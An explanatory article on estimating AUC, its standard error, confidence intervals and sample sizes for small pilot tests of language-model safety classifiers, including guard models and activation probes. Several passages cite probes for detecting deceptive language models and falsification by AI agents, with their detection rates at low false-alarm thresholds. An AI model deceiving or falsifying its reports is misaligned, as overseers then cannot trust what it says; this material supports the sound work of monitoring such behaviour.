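# Statistical uncertainty and sample size in small pilot evaluations of language model safety classifiers

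## What a pilot evaluation of a safety classifier measures

A safety classifier is a system that scores an item for being harmful, deceptive or otherwise unsafe. The item may be a user's prompt, a language model's response, or the model's internal activity while it processes and generates text. Developers use these classifiers to block requests, to send doubtful ones to a person or a more expensive check, and to look for signs that a model is misleading its users. Before relying on a classifier, a team will often run a pilot, a small first evaluation that comes before any decision about a larger one. The team typically tests the classifier on about a hundred labelled items and summarizes the result as a single number, the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

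### Three kinds of classifier and their scores

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to begin its output with one of two tokens (the units in which a model produces text), "safe" or "unsafe". Before producing this verdict, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the score comes from those probabilities.

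*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which presents a guard model for Taiwanese usage, describes how to compute a score from the first token the model generates. The token's log-probability is exponentiated to get a probability p. The score is p if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". For example, a log-probability of −0.105 on "unsafe" gives a score of 0.90, and one of −0.223 on "safe" gives 1 − 0.80, or 0.20. Chu and colleagues used these scores to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, but the same scores can be used for the ROC curve.

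Because p is a share of the whole vocabulary, 1 − p counts any probability the model put on irrelevant tokens as probability of "unsafe". Suppose the model puts 0.45 on "safe", 0.40 on "unsafe" and 0.15 on other tokens for one item. It writes "safe", and the score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. For a second item, it puts 0.50 on "unsafe" and 0.40 on "safe". It writes "unsafe", and the score is 0.50. The item the model called safe now ranks as more dangerous than the one it called unsafe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) avoids this by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the sum for the two words, which gives 0.47 for the first item and 0.56 for the second. *ShieldGemma* (2024) does much the same with "Yes" and "No". A model fine-tuned to answer in one of two words should rarely put so much probability on other tokens, so the choice of method will usually matter little.

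Some guard models write other text before the verdict. *OpenGuardrails*, which presents a competing system, claims that Qwen3Guard cannot have an adjustable threshold for this reason. The problem looks solvable. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) write the start of the answer themselves, stop where the verdict must come next, and compare the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that point.

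An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the text, adds a constant and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) use only the activations for the last token of the response. Either way, the probe requires very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

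The remaining option is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model instructed to judge the item. Kramár and colleagues parse its answer, which yields a decision but no score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, got a score by giving the model two possible continuations, one judging the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converting their likelihoods into a probability. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is easier, but it worked badly for Chegini and colleagues, catching nothing on several datasets once they held false alarms to 1%. A classifier can also combine prompting with a probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, append a classification instruction to the user's message and apply a probe to the activations at the end of it.

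A score is useful because it lets a team move the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. Users of guard models commonly leave the threshold at 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 for two fine-tuned guard models.

### From scores to a ROC curve

Suppose a classifier scores six made-up items. The three harmful items score 0.92 (A), 0.71 (B) and 0.38 (C), and the three harmless items score 0.55 (x), 0.20 (y) and 0.07 (z). The threshold starts so high that the classifier flags nothing, then drops past one item at a time. Each threshold gives a detection rate (the share of harmful items flagged) and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items flagged).

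| Threshold | Items flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | A, B | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.45 | A, B, x | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | A, B, x, C | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.10 | A, B, x, C, y | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | all six | 1 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve joins these points, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It is a staircase that rises by a third at each harmful item and moves right by a third at each harmless one. Its height is 2/3 over the first third of its width and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

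The same number comes out of a count that needs no curve. Three harmful and three harmless items make nine pairs with one of each. In eight of them the harmful item has the higher score, and the only failure is C against x. That is 8/9 again, and the agreement is no accident. Each harmless item accounts for one column of the area, a third wide, and the height of the column is the share of harmful items that score above it. Adding up the columns is adding up the correctly ranked pairs. In general:

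AUC = (correctly ranked pairs + half the tied pairs) ÷ (harmful items × harmless items)

The AUC estimates the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists and pointed out that counting correctly ranked pairs gives the Wilcoxon, or Mann-Whitney, statistic, which statisticians already knew well. The equivalence requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In their worked example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans on a five-point scale of suspicion. The reader ranked the equivalent of 2,642 of the 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.893.

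The count depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score or converting every probability to log-odds doesn't change it. Rounding can change it by creating ties. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports an audit of verifier models that judge an agent's memories, not safety. The median probability they gave the losing verdict was about one in ten billion. At that level, single-precision arithmetic stores the winning probability as exactly 1, so items that the model scored differently become ties. Using log-odds avoids these ties.

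Ties discard ranking information. Suppose the classifier in the six-item example had returned only a verdict, with the cut at 0.5. It flags A, B and x. Four pairs are now right, four are tied and one is wrong, so the AUC drops from 8/9 to 6/9, although the classifier's underlying scores have not changed. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that, for models that check mathematical answers, an AUC computed from bare verdicts is valid but discards most of the information in the probabilities. Replacing the verdicts with numbers does not restore that information. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), some judge models had no continuous output, so the experimenters assigned 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 or less to the unsafe labels. An AUC computed from these values still reflects only a few coarse grades. A reader who compares two classifiers should therefore check how each one's scores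 were produced.

### Samples, intervals and power

An AUC computed on a hundred items describes only those items, but a team wants to know how the classifier performs on the larger population they came from. If the team draws 50 prompts at random from a log of 4,000 harmful prompts, the 4,000 are the population and the 50 are the sample.

Suppose the classifier would flag 80% of the whole log. It might flag 42 items in one sample of 50 and 37 in another. The standard deviation of the detection rate over many such samples is its standard error, which here is a little under 6 percentage points.

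In practice the team has one sample. If the classifier flags 40 of the 50, the textbook method takes 80% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 91%. The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval, and means that about 95% of intervals computed this way from repeated samples should contain the true rate.

The coverage of an interval method is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. Suppose the true detection rate is 98%. In 36% of samples of 50 items, the classifier will miss nothing, and the method will return an interval of zero width at 100%, which excludes the true value. The coverage of this "95%" interval is therefore about 64%.

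Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose a classifier truly catches 80% of harmful items, and a team wants to show with a sample of 50 such items that it beats a standard of 70%. To keep the risk of declaring success for a classifier that only equals the standard at or below 5%, the team must require at least 41 detections. The classifier would reach 41 detections in only 44% of samples, so the pilot would fail to show its real advantage more often than not.

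### The running example

From here on, the example is a pilot with 50 harmful and 50 harmless items and an observed AUC of 0.85. These items form 2,500 pairs, of which the classifier ranked the equivalent of 2,125 correctly. The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pairs come from only 100 items, each of which appears in 50 pairs. If a single harmful item fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would drop from 0.85 to 0.83. Hanley and McNeil stress that the pairs are not independent, and the standard error of the AUC has to account for this.

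Tests of this size appear in the literature. The smallest test set of McKenzie and colleagues had 86 items, half of them high-stakes, and they also wrote about a hundred adversarial cases by hand. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) computes AUCs from even fewer items, 10 runs of a safe model and 10 of a version with its safeguards removed. At one model size, a single low-scoring safe run lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.98. Even splits between the classes are also common. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on very few positive examples but tested them on equal numbers of each class. The share of harmful items, called the base rate, is rarely this high in live traffic, but the AUC does not depend on it because every pair it compares contains one item of each class.

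The example starts by assuming that the team drew the items independently, labelled them correctly and kept them out of the classifier's training data. Even under these favourable assumptions, two very different classifiers can have the same AUC of 0.85. One might score 70% of harmful items above every harmless item and scatter the rest randomly among the harmless ones. Another might score 70% of harmless items below every harmful item and scatter the rest randomly among the harmful ones. The first catches 70% of harmful items with no false alarms, while the second catches about 7% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

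### What a team may want to know

Sometimes a team only wants to check that its pipeline works: that the labels aren't reversed, the scores come from the right token and no item drops out unnoticed. *Memory Is a Derivation* sensibly counts an item as a scoring error if neither verdict word appears among the recorded probabilities, rather than giving it a default score in the middle of the scale. An AUC of 0.15 would suggest reversed labels, but flipping the scores is legitimate only if the team finds the reversal in the code. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) describes a score whose better sign changed from one collection of texts to another, so anyone who picked the sign by its AUC would be using the test labels to choose it.

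Comparing 0.85 with 0.5 tests whether the classifier has any signal, but that signal may not be harmfulness. If the harmful responses in a test set happen to be longer, a word count will also beat 0.5. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* therefore recommends comparing the classifier with response length and simple style features before calling its output a safety score.

Measuring how strong a signal is requires more precision than detecting one. Intervals of 0.60 to 0.97 and 0.80 to 0.90 both exclude 0.5, but a team would plan quite differently depending on which it had.

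A team that already has a classifier will ask if a new one is better, and the answer can depend on the measure. The AUC averages over all possible review budgets, but a team has only one. Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with a judge model's own probabilities on a set of school mathematics problems. For one of their models, they did not establish a difference in AUC, but when each method could send 5% of answers for review, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

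Whether a classifier is fit for use is the most demanding question, since the answer depends on a threshold, the two error rates at that threshold, the base rate and the consequences of each kind of mistake. A very high AUC is not enough to establish fitness. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUC of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. Fitness also depends on the intended job. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, against 55% for the best language model they tested. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models in the comparison could act alone where a false alarm affects a user. They thought the same probe could be useful at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40% as a first filter,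 where a false alarm leads only to a second look by a larger model.

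## How the AUC varies with sample size and class balance

If the 2,500 pairs in the example were independent, the AUC would have the standard error of an ordinary proportion, which is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 2,500, or 0.007. The team could then distinguish a classifier with an AUC of 0.85 from one with an AUC of 0.88. A realistic standard error for 50 harmful and 50 harmless items is about 0.039, more than five times as large.

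### Two sources of variation

The pairs form a grid with a row for each harmful item and a column for each harmless one. A cell holds 1 if the pair is ranked correctly, 0 if it is ranked wrongly and ½ if it is tied, so the AUC is the average of all 2,500 cells. Cells in the same row tend to have the same value because they share a harmful item, and cells in the same column because they share a harmless one. If the classifier scores a subtly worded harmful request near the bottom, nearly all 50 cells in its row are 0, and the same happens in the column of a harmless question about poisons that scores near the top.

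The AUC can be off because the sample's harmful items, its harmless items, or both are unusually easy or hard to classify. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) therefore treats the problem as a two-way analysis of variance with one observation per cell.

To measure the two contributions, take the average of each row and each column. A row average is the share of harmless items that one harmful item outscores, and a column average is the share of harmful items that outscore one harmless item. If the row averages vary a lot from one harmful item to the next, the AUC depends heavily on which harmful items the team happened to draw. The same goes for the column averages and the harmless items. To a close approximation:

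Variance of the AUC = (variance of row averages ÷ harmful items) + (variance of column averages ÷ harmless items)

In the six-item example from the previous section, the harmful items A and B outscored all three harmless items and C outscored two, so the row averages are 1, 1 and 2/3. The column averages are 2/3, 1 and 1. Each set has a sample variance of 0.037. Dividing each variance by 3 and adding the results gives 0.025. The square root of that is a standard error of about 0.16, which is so large that the AUC of 0.89 gives a team almost no useful information.

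Each term in the AUC's variance shrinks only as the sample from its own class grows, so adding a thousand harmless items would not reduce the sampling error from the harmful ones.

### The Hanley-McNeil formula

A team planning a pilot has no rows or columns to average yet. Hanley and McNeil offered a way to predict the standard error from the expected AUC and the two class sizes alone. They started from an exact expression, which they credit to earlier work by Bamber. With A for the true AUC, m for the number of harmful items and n for the number of harmless ones, it is:

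Variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] ÷ (m × n)

Q1 is the probability that two random harmful items both score above the same random harmless item. Q2 is the probability that one random harmful item scores above two random harmless ones. If a share h of all harmful items outscores a particular harmless item, then two random harmful items both outscore it with probability h². Q1 is the average of h² over the harmless items, and A is the average of h, so Q1 − A² is the variance of h, which is the variance of the grid's column averages. By the same reasoning, Q2 − A² is the variance of the row averages.

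Q1 and Q2 depend on how the scores are distributed, which nobody knows in advance. Hanley and McNeil's shortcut was to assume that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, which gives:

Q1 = A ÷ (2 − A)

Q2 = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

For A = 0.85, Q1 is 0.85 ÷ 1.15 = 0.7391 and Q2 is 1.445 ÷ 1.85 = 0.7811. Since A² is 0.7225, the variance of the column averages is 0.0166 and that of the row averages is 0.0586. With 50 items in each class, the numerator is 0.1275 + 49 × 0.0166 + 49 × 0.0586 = 3.81. Dividing by 2,500 gives a variance of 0.001525, so the standard error is 0.039. This falls between the values Hanley and McNeil calculated for the same AUC, which were 0.0437 with 40 items per class and 0.0356 with 60.

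About 77% of that variance comes from the harmful items and 22% from the harmless ones. The approximation in the previous subsection leaves out the remaining 1% or so.

About 84 independent pairs would give the same standard error of 0.039. Forming 84 pairs without reusing any item would take 168 items, so comparing every harmful item with every harmless one gets extra information from the 100 items, though less than 2,500 independent pairs would provide. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a rough 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.93, though better methods for this sample size shift the limits somewhat.

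The formula gives these standard errors for other AUCs and class sizes, with the number of harmful items first:

| True AUC | 50/50 | 20/80 | 10/90 | 5/95 | 500/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.016 |
| 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.014 |
| 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| 0.90 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.093 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

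The standard error of the AUC falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many items, and ten times as many items reduce it by a factor of a little over three.

The standard errors at the bottom of the table are smaller, but they are still large relative to the share of pairs that the classifier misorders. At an AUC of 0.95, it misorders 5% of pairs, and a standard error of 0.023 is almost half of that. A balanced pilot of 100 items may therefore not show whether the classifier misorders 2% of pairs or 9%.

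### What an unbalanced test set costs

Class balance does not change the expected AUC, because the AUC compares pairs that each contain one item from each class. Averaged over many samples, the AUC is 0.85 for both 5/95 and 50/50 test sets, but individual results vary almost three times as much with the 5/95 split (a standard error of 0.110 versus 0.039).

Distinguishing these two facts resolves most of an apparent disagreement in the literature. Liu, Xie and Li (2023), in *Implications of imbalanced datasets for empirical ROC-AUC estimation in binary classification tasks*, proved that under common conditions the variance of the AUC rises with imbalance, and they warn that the estimate can become highly volatile. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends the AUC and calls its handling of imbalance a strength. It acknowledges that imbalance has an effect but notes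 that a confidence interval will show how large the effect is. Both positions can be right, provided that people compute the interval. The defence is less convincing where it claims that a confidence interval for accuracy requires bootstrapping (repeated resampling of the test data) or similarly heavy computation. Accuracy on independent items is a proportion, and textbooks have long given intervals for proportions.

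How much precision does imbalance cost? Suppose for simplicity that the row and column averages have the same variance. The variance of the AUC is then proportional to 1/m + 1/n, and the number of balanced items that would give the same precision is:

Balanced equivalent = 4 × m × n ÷ (m + n)

For 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, this is 3,600 ÷ 100 = 36. For 5 and 95, it is 19, so a team that labels 100 items at 5/95 gets the precision of a balanced 19-item pilot. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives a worst-case approximation that depends on class balance in the same way, 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)N), where N is the total number of items and p is the share of positive ones.

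Class imbalance reduces precision more under the Hanley-McNeil assumptions, because most of the variance then comes from the harmful items, which are scarce here. At an AUC of 0.85, the 10/90 test set gives an estimate about as precise as a balanced set of 26 items would, and the 5/95 set about as precise as a balanced set of 14.

Even on a large test set, the AUC can be imprecise if one class is rare. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) simulates a contest modelled on a melanoma-detection challenge, with 3,000 items of which only 51 are positive. The simulated classifiers are independent and each has a true AUC of 0.90, yet the best score in the contest averages 0.956. Some of that inflation comes from picking the winner, and the paper attributes part of it to the large variance that imbalance creates. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the standard error for one such classifier is 0.029,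 about the same as for a balanced set of 125 items.

Random sampling can produce a badly unbalanced pilot unintentionally. If a team draws 100 items at random from traffic in which 1% of items are harmful, there is a 37% chance that the sample will contain no harmful items, which leaves the AUC undefined. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* sets the AUC to ½ in that case, which is convenient in a proof but would mislead readers of an evaluation. Sampling a fixed number of items from each class avoids the problem, but it requires a way of finding harmful items that does not depend on the classifier under test. Otherwise, the sample will tend to contain harmful items that the classifier already scores highly.

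### Where the asymmetry comes from

The formula treats the two classes differently. At an AUC of 0.85, it gives a standard error of 0.078 for 10 harmful and 90 harmless items but 0.049 for 90 harmful and 10 harmless. The difference comes from the exponential distributions that Hanley and McNeil assumed, not from anything about harmfulness.

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so a class with higher scores must also have more widely spread scores. For an AUC of 0.85, the harmful scores need a mean 5.7 times that of the harmless ones, and so they are also 5.7 times as spread out. The harmless items all sit close together near the bottom. Some harmful items land far above them and others land among them, which makes the row averages vary much more than the column averages. (Real scores need not look exponential. Since the AUC depends only on order, it is enough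 that some rescaling of the scores would make both classes exponential.)

Hanley and McNeil checked their assumption by comparing it with normal and gamma distributions and found that the standard error barely changed. For AUCs of 0.8 or more, the exponential version was slightly the more cautious. That reassurance holds up much better for balanced samples than for unbalanced ones. Here are the standard errors for five classifiers, all with an AUC of 0.85:

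| How the scores are arranged | 50/50 | 10/90 | 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in both classes | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| Normal in both classes, with equal spread | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 70% of harmful items above every harmless item, the rest scattered among them | 0.041 | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| 70% of harmless items below every harmful item, the rest scattered among them | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.089 |
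| 85% of harmful items above every harmless item, 15% below every one | 0.050 | 0.113 | 0.038 |

The third and fourth rows are the two classifiers compared in the previous section. They have the same standard error in a balanced pilot, but with 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, the third row's standard error is more than twice the fourth's. The 10/90 split does not increase the fourth classifier's standard error because almost all of its uncertainty comes from the harmless items, and the split includes more of them.

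The last row shows the worst possible case. In *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, Cortes and Mohri cite a result that the variance cannot exceed A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller class, whatever the distributions. A classifier might come close to this limit if it worked perfectly except on one kind of harm that it could not recognize, such as harmful requests in a language missing from its training data.

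Cortes and Mohri reject both approaches because they find the worst-case limit too loose to be useful and the exponential assumption too strong. They note that plots of real rankings often violate that assumption. Their alternative starts from the classifier's error rate and gives equal weight to every ranking with the corresponding number of errors. This avoids assuming a shape for the score distributions, but equal weighting is also an assumption, and there is no particular reason to expect a real classifier to satisfy it.

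Obuchowski reported in 1994 that the Hanley-McNeil formula can understate the number of cases a study needs. The table shows how this can happen even in a balanced sample, since the last three classifiers have larger standard errors at 50/50 than the exponential model predicts. *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve* (Blume, 2009) makes the more general point that projected sample sizes are very sensitive to assumptions about the two quantities behind the variance.

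Switching to another formula does not automatically fix this. A common alternative assumes normal scores in both classes. *Plasma cell-free DNA 5-hydroxymethylcytosine and whole-genome sequencing signatures for early detection*, a cancer study, used it to plan for an AUC of 0.934 with a margin of 0.05 and got 67 people per group, where the Hanley-McNeil formula gives 53. The alternative has a flaw of its own, so this gap is not clear evidence that the Hanley-McNeil formula is too optimistic. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of the alternative alongside a formula for the covariance between two tests. The covariance of a test with itself should equal its variance, but the variance formula lacks a term that the covariance formula includes. For continuous scores with equal spread in both classes,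 the missing term is negative, so leaving it out inflates the required sample size. At an AUC of 0.85 and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 151 items per class without the term and 106 with it.

Once a team has run its pilot, it can estimate both variances directly from the row and column averages of its own scores, without assuming a distribution. In Hanley and McNeil's worked example with brain scans, the direct estimate of the standard error was 0.032, and the exponential shortcut gave 0.031. The direct estimate is reasonable with 50 items in each class, but with five harmful items it rests on only five row averages, and one unusual item can dominate it.

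### Sample size for a target width

The formula also works in reverse. A team can decide how wide an interval it will tolerate and solve for the number of items. With equal classes, a good approximation is:

Items per class ≈ (Q1 + Q2 − 2A²) × (1.96 ÷ half-width)²

At an AUC of 0.85, the first factor is 0.0752. For an interval of plus or minus 0.05, the approximation gives 0.0752 × 39.2², or just under 116. Solving the full equation raises that to 117.

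| Half-width of the 95% interval | Items per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 117 | 234 |
| 0.03 | 322 | 644 |
| 0.02 | 723 | 1,446 |

A pilot with 50 items per class falls between the first two rows, with a half-width of 0.077. These counts assume independent items, and rewordings of the same prompt add much less information than the same number of independent prompts.

The AUC needs somewhat more data than accuracy does. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) calculates that estimating an accuracy of 85% to within 5 percentage points takes 196 cases in total, compared with 234 for an AUC of 0.85. *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2004) reached a similar conclusion from a bound that assumes nothing about the score distributions. In the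 worst case from the previous subsection, the AUC would need 196 items in each class.

For unequal classes, the web calculator *Calculate the sample size necessary to estimate an AUROC* turns the Hanley-McNeil formula into a quadratic equation in the total number of items. The user enters the expected AUC, the share of positive cases and the width of the confidence interval. If 10% of the items are harmful, a half-width of 0.05 at an AUC of 0.85 requires about 930 items, 93 of them harmful. That is four times the total for a balanced set, although it includes slightly fewer harmful items. The result depends heavily on the assumption that scores are exponentially distributed. If they were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the total would be about 600.

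The calculator takes the full width of the interval, which is twice the half-width. For an expected AUC of 0.9, equal classes and a full width of 0.1, Monti and colleagues get 158 cases. Someone who wanted plus or minus 0.05 and entered 0.05 instead of 0.1 would get about 627.

Any such plan also depends on the true AUC, which is unknown. A team that takes the 0.85 from its pilot and wants a half-width of 0.05 in a larger evaluation will aim for 117 items per class. But the pilot's rough interval ran from 0.77 to 0.93. A true AUC of 0.77 would require 170 items per class, and one of 0.93 only 56. A cautious team would plan for an AUC of 0.77.

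The interval's width also varies from sample to sample. Suppose the true AUC is 0.85 and the team collects its planned 117 items per class. If the observed AUC is 0.82, the half-width is 0.054, which misses the target of 0.05. In a thesis at the University of Western Ontario, Lu points out that the usual formulas give samples that are too small because they ignore the probability of reaching the planned precision, and derives formulas that let the planner set that probability. For a safety classifier, missing the target by 0.004 hardly matters, since the target is usually an arbitrary round number. It matters more when a decision rule requires the interval's lower limit to exceed a fixed value.

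### When harmful items cost more

So far we have treated all items as equally easy to get, but harmful items are often harder to get than harmless ones. A team can pull thousands of harmless prompts from a log, while one convincing example of deception may take an expert an afternoon to write and a second expert to check. A team with a fixed budget then has to decide how to divide it between harmful and harmless items.

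Spending a little more on harmful items reduces their part of the variance, and spending it on harmless items reduces theirs. At the best split, the last hour of work gains the same either way, because otherwise the team could do better by moving an hour across. Buying one more harmful item reduces the variance by about (variance of row averages) ÷ m². Dividing that by the item's cost, doing the same for the harmless items and setting the two equal gives:

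m ÷ n = √[(variance of row averages ÷ variance of column averages) × (cost of a harmless item ÷ cost of a harmful item)]

When harmful and harmless items cost the same, an even split is best if the two variances are equal. Under the exponential assumption at an AUC of 0.85, the best ratio of harmful to harmless items is √(0.0586 ÷ 0.0166), or about 1.9, which means 65 harmful and 35 harmless items out of 100. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*, observed that researchers commonly sample equal numbers out of habit, and derived the best ratio for estimating the AUC. Emir and colleagues describe equal allocation as optimally efficient, which is not true in general.

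An uneven split is unlikely to be much better than an even one. Moving from 50/50 to 65/35 lowers the standard error from 0.039 to 0.037 if the exponential assumption is right, but raises it to 0.044 if the harmless scores are instead the widely spread ones. A team with no evidence about its score distributions therefore has more to lose than to gain by departing from 50/50.

Suppose that a harmful item takes four minutes to prepare and a harmless one takes one minute. A pilot with 50 of each then takes 250 minutes. With equal variances, the rule gives one harmful item for every two harmless ones, so the same 250 minutes allows 42 harmful and 82 harmless items. For normal scores with equal spread, this change lowers the standard error from 0.038 to 0.036. Under the exponential assumption, it raises the standard error from 0.039 to 0.040, because harmful items matter more to the standard error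 and this almost exactly offsets their longer preparation time. A fourfold difference in preparation time is therefore a weak reason to abandon an even split.

The case for an unequal split is stronger when a harmful item costs 25 times as much as a harmless one. The rule for equal variances then gives five harmless items for each harmful one, so the budget for a pilot with 50 of each would buy 43 harmful and 225 harmless items. The standard error falls under both assumptions, from 0.038 to 0.031 with normal scores and from 0.039 to 0.038 with exponential ones, though the gain may be small.

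A team may have 50 harmful items, such as confirmed cases of deception, and no way to produce more, while harmless items are easy to get. Going from 50 harmless items to 500 lowers the standard error from 0.039 to 0.035 under the exponential assumption, and from 0.038 to 0.028 with normal scores. An unlimited supply would lower these only to 0.034 and 0.027, because the variance from having only 50 harmful items remains.

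## Confidence intervals for the AUC at about a hundred items

The rough interval of 0.77 to 0.93 for the running example is the observed AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It uses the same standard error at both ends, although the standard error falls as the true AUC rises. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.047 for a classifier with a true AUC at the lower limit, 0.773, so an observed 0.85 would be only 1.6 standard errors above the true value. At the upper limit, 0.927, the standard error would be 0.028, and 0.85 would be 2.8 standard errors below the true value. The interval therefore leaves out some low values that fit the data reasonably well and includes some high values that fit badly.

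The problem gets worse when harmful items are scarce. With 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, the standard error is 0.078 and the plain interval runs from 0.697 to 1.003, although no AUC can exceed 1. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) report in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* that the statistics package SAS resets such a limit to 1. This does not change the lower limit.

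### DeLong's standard error

The running example gives only an AUC and two class sizes, so the standard error has to come from a formula. A team with the individual scores can instead estimate it directly from the row and column averages. This is DeLong's method, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988.

The averages can be computed from ranks without building the grid. If the six items are ranked from 1 for the lowest score to 6 for the highest, the harmful item C has rank 3 overall and rank 1 among the harmful items. The difference, 2, is the number of harmless items below it, and dividing that by 3, the total number of harmless items, gives C's row average of 2/3.

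Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025) note in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* that DeLong's method overestimates the variance on average when the scores are continuous. In the running example, the excess would be about 1.4% of the variance, or less than 1% of the standard error, which is too small to matter.

Even with a better standard error, the plain interval is symmetric around the estimate, so it can extend above 1, the largest possible AUC. In the six-item example, an AUC of 0.89 plus or minus 1.96 DeLong standard errors gives an interval from 0.58 to 1.20.

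### The logit interval

One way to respect the limit at 1 is to calculate the interval on a scale that has no limit. The log-odds (or logit) of the AUC is ln(A ÷ (1 − A)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. For the running example:

1. The log-odds of 0.85 is ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) = 1.735.
2. The standard error on the new scale is the old one divided by A(1 − A), which is 0.039 ÷ 0.1275 = 0.306.
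3. Going 1.96 of these standard errors either side of 1.735 gives 1.134 and 2.335.
4. Converting back with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) gives 0.757 and 0.912.

The resulting interval, about 0.76 to 0.91, extends 0.09 below the estimate and 0.06 above it. The same steps give 0.63 to 0.95 for the 10/90 test set. For the six-item example, they give 0.26 to 0.99, which is too wide to establish much.

The standard error in step 2 can come from the Hanley-McNeil formula, as it does here, or from DeLong's method. A team that has its scores should use DeLong's.

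### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the pilot. The team draws 50 harmful items at random from its 50, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. It draws 50 harmless items in the same way, computes the AUC of the resample, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these AUCs.

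Drawing within each class keeps every resample at 50/50, as in the original design. If the team drew from all the items together, the class sizes would vary between resamples. With 5 harmful and 95 harmless items, about 0.6% of resamples would contain no harmful items, so their AUC would be undefined.

Bootstrap limits cannot exceed 1, but otherwise the method offers less than its popularity suggests, because its interval is often close to the plain one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.818 for an activation probe on 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, with a bootstrap interval of 0.70 to 0.93. The Hanley-McNeil formula and the plain method also give 0.70 to 0.93, while the logit interval is 0.68 to 0.91.

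*Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves when the number of defaults is small* (2009), a paper on credit scoring, describes similar agreement in earlier work by Engelmann and colleagues. They drew small samples from a very large set of loans and found that normal and bootstrap intervals were nearly the same even with only ten defaulters, and that both contained the value from the full data. However, agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for either, because both can give intervals that are too narrow in the same way.

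Drawing more resamples cannot make up for missing items. Five harmful items can form only 126 different resamples, and none of these contains a kind of harm that the original five lacked.

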